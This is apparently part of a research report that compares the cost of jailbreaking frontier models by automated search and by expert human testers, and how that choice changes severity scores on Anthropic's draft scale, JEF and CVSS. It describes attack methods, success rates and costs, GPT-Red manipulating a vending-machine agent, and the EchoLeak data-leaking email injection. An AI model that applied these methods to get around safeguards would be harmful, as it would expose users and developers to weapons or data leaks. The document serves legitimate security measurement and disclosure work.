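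## What automated search costs compared with human effort

In tests from 2026, automated search found universal jailbreaks of two leading models for less than $300 each. It found none for two others, and the size of that search suggests that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000. Skilled people have broken well-defended models in a few hours. These figures are hard to compare because each team counted different costs and defined success differently.

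### The price of a universal jailbreak

The widest comparison of prices comes from FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most adapted from public papers, code and forums, and wrote software that can combine them in more than 100 million ways. The software drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester picked another 500. The team tried all 1,500 on four companies' flagship models during the weeks of June 29 and July 13, 2026.

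The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the team tested each combination in stages. A combination first had to get real help with at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then with at least half of 24 new ones. The team tried all 72 requests only with combinations that passed both stages. A combination that worked on at least three quarters of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

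| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in the expert's 500 | Average cost of one, by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found, estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found, estimated at over $14,000 |

The average cost is what FAR.AI paid to use the model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The random search of Grok 4.5 therefore cost about $3,700 in total. Software graded the answers. People checked 600 of them and found that the software had missed 23.6 percent of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the failures, so the true counts are probably higher.

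#### Two automated attackers, two labels

An attacker needs one jailbreak, not 63, so the average can mislead. Timm and colleagues also estimated what a single attacker would spend before finding the first one:

cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts per combination

The cost estimate assumes an attacker who tries each combination on 8 requests and runs a full test on about 100 only if it works on half of them. The estimate is higher when the successful combinations are near-copies of each other, because ten versions of one trick give a searcher fewer separate chances than ten different tricks. For comparison, a second estimate covers an attacker who skips the quick check and gives every combination the full test.

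FAR.AI labels safeguards Weak if this cost is under $500, Moderate up to $5,000, and Strong above that.

| Model and domain | Cost with the quick check | Cost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, chemical | $102 (Weak) | $719 (Moderate) |
| Grok 4.5, radiological and nuclear | $136 (Weak) | $838 (Moderate) |
| Grok 4.5, explosives | $164 (Weak) | $925 (Moderate) |
| Grok 4.5, cyber | $206 (Weak) | $954 (Moderate) |
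| Gemini 3.1 Pro, chemical | $307 (Weak) | $3,300 (Moderate) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, radiological and nuclear | $393 (Weak) | $2,800 (Moderate) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, explosives | $316 (Weak) | $1,900 (Moderate) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, cyber | $581 (Moderate) | $6,200 (Strong) |

If an automated attacker skips the quick check, the search becomes roughly 5 to 11 times as expensive and every entry moves up by one label, even though the models and jailbreaks are the same. Two raters who both assume an automated attacker could therefore still give different labels if they disagree about whether it runs the check.

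The measured cost also depends on the formula. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives cyber as Grok 4.5's weakest domain, with an average cost of $24 per jailbreak. By the estimate for a single attacker, however, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok 4.5 was jailbroken. The average falls with every jailbreak found, whereas the estimate gives less weight to near-copies and to jailbreaks that only just pass.

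All these prices cover only the use of the model. They leave out labor and banned accounts, and they assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. FAR.AI describes them as a measure of difficulty rather than a market price.

#### What "held" means

FAR.AI writes that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held", meaning that none of the 1,500 combinations met the three-quarters bar. The $14,000 figure comes from a standard statistical rule. If none of *n* random tries works, we can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 failures, up to 3 in 1,000 combinations might still work, and FAR.AI's figure is the expected cost of a search at that rate.

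In the estimates by domain, every entry without a universal jailbreak shows the same $14,200, including biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model that the search could never break would also get this figure. The figure therefore depends heavily on how much FAR.AI tested, and a longer search without a success would have raised it.

The biology result also conflicts with FAR.AI's announcement that $58 bought an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested. According to the technical report, neither the random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak of that model for biology.

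FAR.AI left out programs that adapt an attack to the target's replies because running them across so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues note that such programs can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. A "held" result therefore means only that the model withstood a cheap and rather simple automated attacker.

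#### What the expert added

Of the random combinations, 6.3 percent were universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and 1.8 percent were universal jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's combinations succeeded 77 percent of the time on Grok and 46 percent on Gemini. Human judgment therefore made each combination tried about 12 times as likely to succeed on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini.

The expert seems to have exploited the same weak spots as the random combinations, but more efficiently. Across the ten model-domain pairs, the success rates of the random and expert combinations had a correlation of 0.93. Much of the expert's advantage came from reusing a few effective building blocks and leaving out ineffective ones. The random results already show which blocks work, because each block appears in some combinations and not in others, so a program could probably learn much of this skill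 from its own trial runs.

The expert did no better than chance against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, since neither the expert nor random search found anything. But the expert didn't tailor the 500 combinations to any model, and someone who spent a week on Fable 5 alone might have had more success.

### Adaptive attacks on Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), by Franco, who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested the kind of program that FAR.AI left out. The study first reported results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in June 2026, and Franco later added Fable 5.1. An open-weight model without safeguards, running on the laboratory's own computers, wrote attacks for 7,826 harmful requests, and no human expert took part in the search.

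Automated graders often count an answer as harmful because it starts out compliant. Franco therefore sent every apparent success to five models from five companies and counted it only if at least four judged the answer harmful.

| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search guided by the target's replies | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated rewriting after refusals | 7.7% (partial run) | 4.7% (partial run) | Not run |
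| One persuasive rewording, without feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.2% | 0.04% | Not run |

Fixed disguises produced 97 successes in almost 94,000 attempts on the two older models. This is consistent with FAR.AI's result for Fable 5, which also came from fixed attacks. When the program could react to replies, it got harmful answers from Fable 5 to about one request in twenty. Slightly more than half of the successful branching searches on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 worked at the first step, and each further step added fewer successes.

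These successes are much narrower than FAR.AI's. Franco's program could use a different prompt for each request, while FAR.AI required a single technique to work on three quarters of a domain. The requests also range from insults to ransomware, so the overall rate includes many answers that would matter little to a severity rating. For hacking requests, the branching search succeeded only 4 times on Fable 5 (0.6 percent), compared with 11.4 percent on Opus 4.8.

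Part of Fable 5's advantage came from returning no answer. This happened in 44 percent of the attempts in the two kinds of attack that all three models faced, compared with 9 percent for Opus 4.8. Among the branching searches that did get an answer, the success rates were almost equal, at 9.7 and 10.1 percent. Estimates of an attacker's costs should use the lower success rate across all attempts, because an attacker gains nothing from an attempt that gets no answer. But an attacker who found a way to avoid these non-answers might find Fable 5 no harder to attack than Opus 4.8.

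The percentages also depend on the judges. The strictest of the five confirmed 20 percent of the apparent successes, and the most lenient confirmed 66.5 percent. If Franco had required all five to agree, Fable 5's combined rate for the two shared kinds of attack would have fallen from 2.7 to 0.8 percent. Fable 5.1 looks worst on those attacks, but Franco used a newer attacking model against it, which may explain some of the difference.

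Franco calls the attacks cheap without giving a total price. However, the laboratory ran out of credits during its first attempt at the repeated-rewriting test of Fable 5.1, and gave up on the test because of its cost.

### Hours of expert work

The best figures for human effort come from the UK's AISI, whose testers look for universal jailbreaks before and after models are released. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. Breaking the second took more than 7 hours and a new attack, about 40 times the effort. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies of AISI's red team, adds comparisons between topics and developers.

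| Target | Topic | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two models | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Model released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One model, best-defended topic | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model, other topics | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| Recent models from different developers | Not specified | From about 30 minutes to about 5 hours |

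AISI attributes the improvement mainly to developers' investment in safeguards. A model's capability explains only about 10 percent of the variation in how well it resists attacks, according to data from a public contest that AISI helped run. A rater therefore can't assume that a newer or more capable model takes longer to break.

Comparing hours with dollars requires a price for expert time. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven expert testers recruited through a specialist company spent 144 hours on prompt injections at a cost of about $20,000, or about $139 an hour. At this rate, AISI's 10-minute jailbreak would cost $23 and the 7-hour one about $970.

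The first of these sums is less than the $58 that FAR.AI's random search cost for Grok 4.5. The models were different, but weakly defended models seem to be cheap to break either way, so assuming a human or an automated attacker would make little difference to their ratings. The choice matters more for well-defended models, where an expert could be cheaper, since $970 is far less than the $14,000 that FAR.AI estimated for a random search.

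FAR.AI and AISI both tested GPT-5.5, which allows a closer comparison. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations was a universal jailbreak for the model. The Decoder reports that AISI's jailbreak, which took six hours to develop, worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. At $139 an hour, those six hours would cost about $830. However, OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI's test, so FAR.AI probably faced a harder target.

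A criminal's costs would differ from both sums. An hourly rate covers an expert's time but not the years spent becoming one, and few people have the skill. AISI expects a novice would take far longer than 7 hours. Its testers also use software, including the automated method from February that AISI says generates universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems. "Expert hours" therefore measure only the time a person spends, which may be much less than the total work. Davies calls time a rough metric and says AISI is working on better ones.

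Experts seem able to find flaws even when the developer runs a large automated search. According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips, or about 80 years on a single chip, on automated jailbreak discovery for GPT-5.6. Yet according to OpenAI documentation cited by Penligent, a security company, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the attacks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. We don't know how much of OpenAI's search came before AISI's tests, so we can't use these reports to compare people and software directly.

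### People and programs on the same targets

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares human and automated attackers more directly. OpenAI trained the GPT-Red model to find prompt injections by having it attack other models while they learned to resist. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios from an earlier public competition, while people succeeded in 13 percent.

The automated attacker had a much larger budget than the human ones. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that training it took roughly as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its production models after their initial training. GPT-Red could also test attacks on the target and revise them before submitting one. OpenAI doesn't let outsiders use GPT-Red, so the result shows what a leading developer can build, and few attackers could afford to do the same.

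The results for ordinary GPT-5.5 are more relevant to a severity rating. It did about as well as the people when it could submit only one attack and had no chance to practice, and clearly better when it could practice on the target. An attacker would still need a model that won't refuse the work, but Franco's study shows that open-weight models with their safeguards removed can do it.

The 13 percent may also understate what skilled people can do. Wallace and colleagues describe the figures as average success rates, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns against such averages. Public contests attract beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly, which lowers the average. Comparing people and programs by number of attempts is also unfair, because a program may make orders of magnitude more attempts and still finish sooner. A fairer test would give a skilled team and a program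 the same amount of money and compare what each finds.

Practice seems to be the program's main advantage. In a separate experiment by Wallace and colleagues, an earlier attacking model did better when it could learn from each reply than when it used the same number of queries on independent attempts, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew. Training helped mostly with harder targets. In ten scenarios about stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red made similar progress on the easy ones, but then GPT-5.5 stopped making progress while GPT-Red continued.

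An attacker may be able to practice on a simulation of the target, which makes account bans much less of an obstacle. OpenAI let GPT-Red attack an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. After testing its messages in a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. An outsider would seldom have as close a copy of the target as GPT-Red had.

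In late 2024, OpenAI wrote that automated attackers often repeated known attack strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. An early version of GPT-Red has since found a new class of prompt injection that succeeded more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1, and other researchers found the same class independently at about the same time. Wallace and colleagues still caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, because people may think of scenarios and types of attack that it misses.

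### Success rates for recent models

Developers and testers publish success rates more often than costs. The table compares figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with the single-attempt success rates that Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists for newer models.

| Model | Attack | Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Prompt injection typed by the user | GPT-Red | 0.05% |
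| GPT-5.6 | Prompt injection hidden in other content | GPT-Red, with practice on the model | Below 4% |
| GPT-5.6 | Prompt injection hidden in other content | Saved attacks by people on other models | 0%, after correcting one grading error |
| GPT-5.6 | Attacks and scenarios kept out of its training | Mostly saved attacks | From 11% to almost 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons | One attempt | 1.4% and 2.9% |
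| GPT-6.2 Sol | Jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons | One attempt | 2.3% and 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons | One attempt | 5.7% and 6.2% |

None of these tests measures how severe the successful attacks were. A 2 percent success rate could mean that one request in fifty yields a vague outline, or that it yields complete instructions.

The GPT-5.6 figures range from almost zero to almost half, depending on the attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so it isn't surprising that GPT-Red now does badly against it. The attacks and scenarios kept out of training better indicate how well the model would resist an unfamiliar attacker. OpenAI also tested the model without the extra safeguards used in its products, so real attackers would probably succeed less often than GPT-Red did in the test where it could practice.

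Gray Swan's rates look low partly because they cover only one attempt. If attempts were independent, a 1.4 percent chance would grow to about 50 percent after 50 attempts, though the real figure would probably be lower. The ranking of models may also change with more attempts, if one model fails every time on a few requests and another fails occasionally on all of them.

People supply many of the attacks used in these tests. Gray Swan collects attacks through its public contests, and its software can then run them on each new model. In one set of contest results, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, ever succeeded, but they averaged 133 successes each. The average success rate of 2.8 percent per message is therefore a poor guide to the results of either the best testers or the three quarters who never succeeded.

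An attack's chance of success depends on the target model as well as the tester. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, people succeeded on 0.3 percent of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra and on 11.4 percent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

### Which kinds of effort have become cheap

Making another attempt now costs almost nothing. The testers in *Render Before Reading* made 2,894 attempts in 144 hours, about 20 an hour, at roughly $7 each. FAR.AI's random search made at least 40,000 attempts on Grok 4.5 for about $3,700, or at most about 9 cents each. The tasks differed, but that is unlikely to explain a 75-fold gap. These prices support deducting little or nothing from a severity rating for retries, except to account for any accounts an attacker may lose by retrying on a hosted model.

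Rewording a refused request also costs little, since Franco's program did it with an open-weight model on local hardware. Sorting answers from refusals is inexpensive too. An expert still helps in choosing among known techniques, as the results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show. But a program could probably learn much of that expertise from the records of earlier searches, so raters shouldn't expect it to stay scarce for long.

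Finding one technique that works across a whole domain on a well-defended model is still hard for most attackers. FAR.AI's cheap search couldn't do it. Franco's program attacked one request at a time, so we can't tell from its results whether it could. AISI's staff can do it in hours, but they have rare skills and their own software. Their automated method shows that software can do at least part of the work. If someone published such a program, finding these jailbreaks would abruptly become easier for everyone else. Until then, a developer has some reason to score them as harder to find.

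Inventing a new kind of attack is also still expensive. GPT-Red did it only after a training run that few organizations could pay for.

The tests provide little evidence about the further effort needed to find out whether a harmful answer is correct. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not whether the instructions would work. A program can check whether an exploit works, but someone who asks how to make a chemical weapon would need expert knowledge or a laboratory to tell a good answer from a bad one, and automated jailbreaking doesn't provide either.

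## Two flaws scored under both assumptions

Assuming an automated attacker instead of a human one can raise the severity rating of a hypothetical jailbreak by one or two levels on Anthropic's draft scale. The change doesn't affect the CVSS score of EchoLeak, a real prompt injection, if the analyst follows FIRST's rules. It affects scores in 0DIN's JEF, which ignores effort, only if the rater counts adapted versions of a jailbreak as the same flaw.

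### An invented jailbreak on Anthropic's scale

Suppose a researcher gets a model to find serious vulnerabilities in several kinds of software, including some that other tools miss. The technique takes dozens of skilled rewordings of the prompt for each new target, and the researcher reports it only to the developer.

Anthropic scores capability gain from 0 to 4. In this example, the other three axes also run from 0 to 4, and a total of 1 to 4 is Low, 5 to 8 is Medium, 9 to 12 is High, and 13 to 16 is Critical. These bands and all the scores below are invented, and Anthropic's own bands could assign the same totals to different levels.

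| Axis | Human attacker | Automated attacker, with credit for secrecy | Automated attacker, no credit for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| Level | Medium | High | Critical |

Read literally, Anthropic's draft gives credit for secrecy, because confidentiality alone is enough for a zero on discoverability. A rater who follows that wording must enter zero no matter how powerful a search program they assume. To reach Critical, the rater has to argue that other people's programs will find the technique even if the researcher keeps it secret.

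If each level is four times as serious as the one below, the jailbreak counts as 16 times as serious when rated Critical as when rated Medium, even though the model does the same things for anyone who uses the jailbreak.

The costs testers measured in 2026 support the higher ease score better than the higher discoverability score. Extra attempts cost only cents, so dozens of rewordings are hardly an obstacle. But automated searches had little success with hacking requests on Claude Fable 5. For a model defended that well, a discoverability score of 0 or 1 seems right, which makes the jailbreak High, though Critical is easier to justify for a weakly defended model.

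However, if the rater takes one point off ease because the attacker loses accounts when attempts fail, the total falls from 9 to 8 and the rating drops from High back to Medium.

The ratings also depend on the weights. If ease and discoverability counted half as much, the three totals would be 5.5, 7 and 9 out of 12. With four equal bands, those are Medium, High and High, so assuming an automated attacker could raise this jailbreak's rating by only one level.

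### Whether the levels still separate reports

One jailbreak isn't enough to tell whether assuming an automated attacker makes every report look equally urgent. The invented axes allow 500 combinations of scores with capability gain above zero. The table shows how these divide among the levels if each combination is equally likely.

| Level | All four axes vary | Ease and discoverability fixed at 4 | Fixed at 4, with new boundaries |
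|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 0% | 15% |
| Medium | 43% | 0% | 35% |
| High | 43% | 50% | 35% |
| Critical | 7% | 50% | 15% |

If every jailbreak gets the maximum score for ease and discoverability, Low and Medium disappear and half of all reports become Critical. That would be a serious problem for a team whose deadlines depend on the labels. But the totals still run from 9 to 16, so the maintainer of the scale could divide that range into four new bands and get a better spread than before. These results assume that reports fall evenly across the combinations of scores. Real reports won't, and they may be more clustered.

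New boundaries are also unnecessary if the assumed attacker has a limited budget. Suppose the attacker's program finds half of the reported jailbreaks within its budget. Those get 4 for discoverability and the others get 0, while all still get 4 for ease. A quarter of the combinations are then Medium, half are High and a quarter are Critical.

The assumed attacker can change the order of reports as well as their levels. A public one-line trick that gives attackers a small advantage on a few tasks might score 1, 1, 4 and 4, for a total of 10 under either assumption, because nobody needs a program to find or use it. The researcher's jailbreak scores 6 for a human attacker, so staff would fix the public trick first. For an automated attacker, the jailbreak scores 13 without credit for secrecy, so staff would fix it first. With that credit it scores 9, and the trick stays first by one point.

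Either order could be right. Attackers can use the public trick today, but the researcher's jailbreak would do more damage if somebody found it. The choice between them depends on how soon that is likely to happen, which neither total measures.

### Log4Shell and the falling baseline

Better tools can also lower a rating. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the same finding drops to CJS-0 once every scanner detects the vulnerability. Mitchell notes that existing AI models can find it too.

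The two effects can act on the same jailbreak at different speeds. In this hypothetical history, the developer never fixes the researcher's jailbreak, and the rater does not lower its severity rating for being secret.

| Months after the report | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | Medium |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 | Medium |
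| 12 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 | High |
| 18 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 11 | High |
| 24 | 0 | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | None | CJS-0 |

The rating climbs for a year and a half as programs get better at finding and operating jailbreaks, then falls sharply as other tools become able to do the hacking without one. A single new open-weight model might improve both kinds of tool, so a rater can't tell from the release alone which way a rating should move.

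The final drop to CJS-0 is mostly a result of the scoring rule. A jailbreak with a capability gain of 1 still gets points for breadth, ease and discoverability, but at 0 the rater stops scoring and rates it CJS-0. This often makes little difference for a human attacker. A narrow, difficult and secret jailbreak with a capability gain of 1 totals 1, so losing that point moves it from Low to CJS-0. If ease and discoverability are both 4, the same jailbreak totals 9, and losing one point moves it from High to CJS-0. If it also has the maximum breadth, it drops from Critical to CJS-0.

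Assuming an automated attacker therefore makes the rating depend heavily on whether the capability gain is exactly zero, and the two sides disputed this in the Fable 5 episode. Anthropic's tests on weaker models suggest a capability gain of 0 for the Amazon finding. Suppose an official had instead scored the gain at 1 because of the exploit demonstration, with 1 for breadth and 4 for ease. The total would be 6 (Medium) with credit for Amazon's private report and 10 (High) without it. A rater who thinks a jailbreak adds very little would need a fractional score, or a rule that limits the other axes when capability gain is low.

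### The same jailbreak in JEF

0DIN's formula has no term for effort, so the assumed attacker can affect the score only through what the rater counts as one flaw. Suppose the jailbreak works on the models of 3 out of 5 vendors, on 6 out of 10 models and on half of the subjects, with a fidelity of 0.8. Its score is

10 × (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 6.3

Now suppose a program rewrites the technique until a version of it works on every vendor's models and every subject. With the same fidelity, the score becomes

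10 × (0.25 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 9.4

Of the 3.1 extra points, 1.5 come from the new subjects, 1.0 from the new vendors and 0.6 from the new models. The jailbreak would go from Medium to Critical on the CVSS bands.

The points for adapting the tactic to new subjects are easy to defend, since 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* treats a tactic as riskier the more people can reuse or adapt it. But its description of blast radius doesn't mention rewriting the tactic for each vendor or model. If the rater counts only adaptation to new subjects, the score is 7.8.

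The versions for the other two vendors could then count as separate flaws. If each works on every subject but only on two of the ten models, both from the same vendor, it scores 6.2. The same search has therefore produced either one flaw scored 9.4 or three flaws, one scored 7.8 and two scored 6.2.

Each vendor has its own safeguards and can't patch another's, so checking whether one fix blocks both versions works less well across vendors. Vendors could instead share the reported examples and see whether a classifier trained on them catches the adapted versions. A single score makes sense if it does, but if each version needs its own fix, adding up their reach exaggerates what any one version can do.

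It is also far from certain that a search would reach every vendor. FAR.AI broke only two of the four models on its AI Security Leaderboard, each in four of the five domains. Even if we treat all of FAR.AI's successful combinations as one flaw and keep the invented fidelity of 0.8, the score is only

10 × (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 6.8

A stronger search might do better, but the answers it gets might be worse on harder targets. 0DIN averages fidelity across the models and subjects tested. If the average fell to 0.5, a jailbreak that reached everything would score 8.5 instead of 9.4.

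### EchoLeak in CVSS

EchoLeak, listed as CVE-2025-32711, was a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's emails and documents. An attacker could email hidden instructions to an employee. When Copilot later used that email to answer a question, it could leak the company's data without the employee clicking on anything.

These answers in CVSS 3.1 fit an attack of that kind:

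| Metric | Answer | Value in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack Complexity | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges Required | None | 0.85 |
| User Interaction | None | 0.85 |
| Scope | Changed (harm reaches beyond the flawed component) | Selects the version of the formula |
| Confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity | Low | 0.22 |
| Availability | None | 0 |

The analyst first multiplies the four values for how someone could exploit the flaw:

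exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

Then come the three kinds of loss:

combined loss = 1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0.22)(1 − 0) ≈ 0.657

impact = 7.52 × (0.657 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.657 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 4.72

The base score is 1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89), which rounds up to 9.3, or Critical. If Attack Complexity is High, its value falls from 0.77 to 0.44, which lowers exploitability from 3.89 to about 2.22. The score is then 1.08 × (4.72 + 2.22), which rounds up to 7.5, or High.

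In version 3.1, FIRST reserves High for attacks that depend on conditions outside the attacker's control, such as details of the particular target that the attacker has to learn first. The work of devising an injection email like this one comes before the attack, so the time it takes does not affect the rating. If the same email works on one company after another, the complexity is Low, whether an expert spent a long time devising it or a program did the work.

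Another reason to leave search effort out is that FIRST reserves the base metrics for qualities that don't change over time, and search effort does change. If it counted, EchoLeak's base score could rise from 7.5 to 9.3 when somebody released a better search program, even if Copilot stayed the same.

Attack Complexity is harder to score in version 4.0 because it covers getting around built-in defenses. If the assistant has a filter for hidden instructions, one analyst could reasonably score Attack Complexity High because the injection has to evade the filter. Another could score it Low because an email that evades the filter once will probably do so again. Neither score depends on whether a person or a program wrote the email.

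Assuming an automated attacker might still change how an analyst rates an unreliable injection, because a low success rate can make an attack look difficult. If an email works on only 5 percent of employees and the results are independent, an attacker who sends it to 100 of them will almost certainly succeed at least once. Ordinary mailing software could do this, so a low success rate offers little protection even without an AI attacker.

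Other judgments about EchoLeak affect its score almost as much as Attack Complexity does. If an analyst counts the employee's question to Copilot as user interaction, the score drops from 9.3 to 8.2. It also drops to 8.2 if the analyst counts no user interaction but treats the harm as staying within one component. Either choice lowers the rating from Critical to High, even if analysts agree about the attacker's skill.

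### Scores that bunch together

CVSS avoids the dispute over search effort, but it may distinguish poorly between AI flaws for other reasons. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) cites research by Bahar and Wazan that found CVSS 3.1 scores vary too little across individual attacks on language models.

Attackers can reach most hosted chatbots over a network, without special privileges or help from another person. The answers about exploitation are therefore nearly always the same, and only the impact metrics can separate one jailbreak from another. But those metrics measure harm to computer systems, and many jailbreaks cause harm outside those systems.

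The supermarket's recipe chatbot wrote a football poem, which its owner had ruled out. An analyst could call this a small loss of integrity and score it 5.3. By the same reasoning, a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon also scores 5.3, because it reveals none of the company's secrets and leaves the chatbot running normally. Changing the assumed attacker wouldn't help, because the score leaves out how much harm the output could do.

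Nagaraja and Bahsi argue that CVSS can still distinguish threats if analysts score whole attack paths. They demonstrate this on a medical assistant connected to patient records, using diagrams called attack-defense trees. In a simple example, an attacker must first control what enters the model's prompt, either as a malicious user or by intercepting traffic, and then use a prompt injection to leak the records. Two injections that score the same in isolation can score differently once the analyst includes the steps before them.

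The assumed attacker matters again in this method when analysts rate how effective a defense is. Nagaraja and Bahsi represent a defense as a change to the CVSS answers for one step on a path. If a safety filter changes Attack Complexity from Low to High, the exploitability of that step falls by 43 percent. That reduction is fair if the filter stops nearly all attempts, but generous if a program can defeat it by trying again.

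In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) show how much a threat's severity score can depend on the setting. They reviewed 198 papers on attacks and defenses, then used CVSS 3.1 to score threats in particular deployments. Impersonating a user scored 6.4 when the model ran on an external server, but 5.0 when it ran on the user's own device, because the attacker then needed physical access. Wasting a system's paid usage scored higher when the privileges required changed from High to None. Both scores changed because the attacker's access changed, and Moia and colleagues didn't have to estimate anyone's skill.

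### Disagreement between raters

A scale can also fail when two people score the same flaw differently. For jailbreaks, the evidence of this is mostly indirect. Gleave describes developers disputing a flaw's severity, but they may read the criteria differently or just prefer a lower rating. The five AI judges in Franco's study disagreed widely on the simpler question of whether an answer was harmful at all.

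On the invented version of CJS, where totals run from 1 to 16, two raters whose totals differ by one point would assign different levels in only 3 of the 15 possible cases. For the researcher's jailbreak, the choice of attacker and the treatment of secrecy together moved the total by 7 points. A 7-point difference always changes the level, and for six of the nine possible starting totals it changes the level by two.

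Raters who agree on everything else could therefore still give very different ratings if nobody told them which attacker to assume. Anthropic could check this by having several raters score the same reports twice, first assuming the attacker is a person and then assuming it is a program on a fixed budget. If the ratings agreed much better within each round than between rounds, the scale would mainly need a clearer definition of the attacker. If they disagreed just as much within each round, Anthropic would need to look at the other axes first, starting with the line between a capability gain of 0 and 1.

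## How the assumption changes disclosure and triage

A developer who receives a confidential report of a jailbreak has to decide how quickly to fix it, how long to keep it secret and whom else to warn. If only people search for jailbreaks, the developer can usually expect some time before anyone else finds the same one. If programs search too, that time may be much shorter. Blocking the reported technique may also achieve less, because a program can then look for a variant.

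### Where to report a jailbreak

The rules for reporting a jailbreak differ widely by company and subject. Anthropic's program for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 is the most open. It pays nothing, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, but researchers may publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

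Jailbreaks that help with biological or chemical weapons go through private programs with stricter terms. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks of safeguards it had not yet released. Gleave quotes terms that forbid participants from discussing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the program without Anthropic's consent. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private program and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). In the previous round, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the NDA covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

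Outside these programs, the options for reporting jailbreaks are poor. OpenAI's public *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes them. Google's AI bounty also excludes them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, although Google encourages researchers to report them in other ways. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the two feedback tools in Google's product. The thumbs-down button produced no acknowledgment, and neither tool let them explain how they had obtained a harmful answer.

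Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher who isn't in a bounty program has nowhere safe to send a weapons-related jailbreak. This slightly overstates the problem at Anthropic, whose May 2026 security bounty policy excludes jailbreaks from rewards but gives an email address for reporting them. Still, an address alone is little assurance, and testing a model for harmful answers may break the developer's usage policy, so some researchers may not feel safe reporting what they find.

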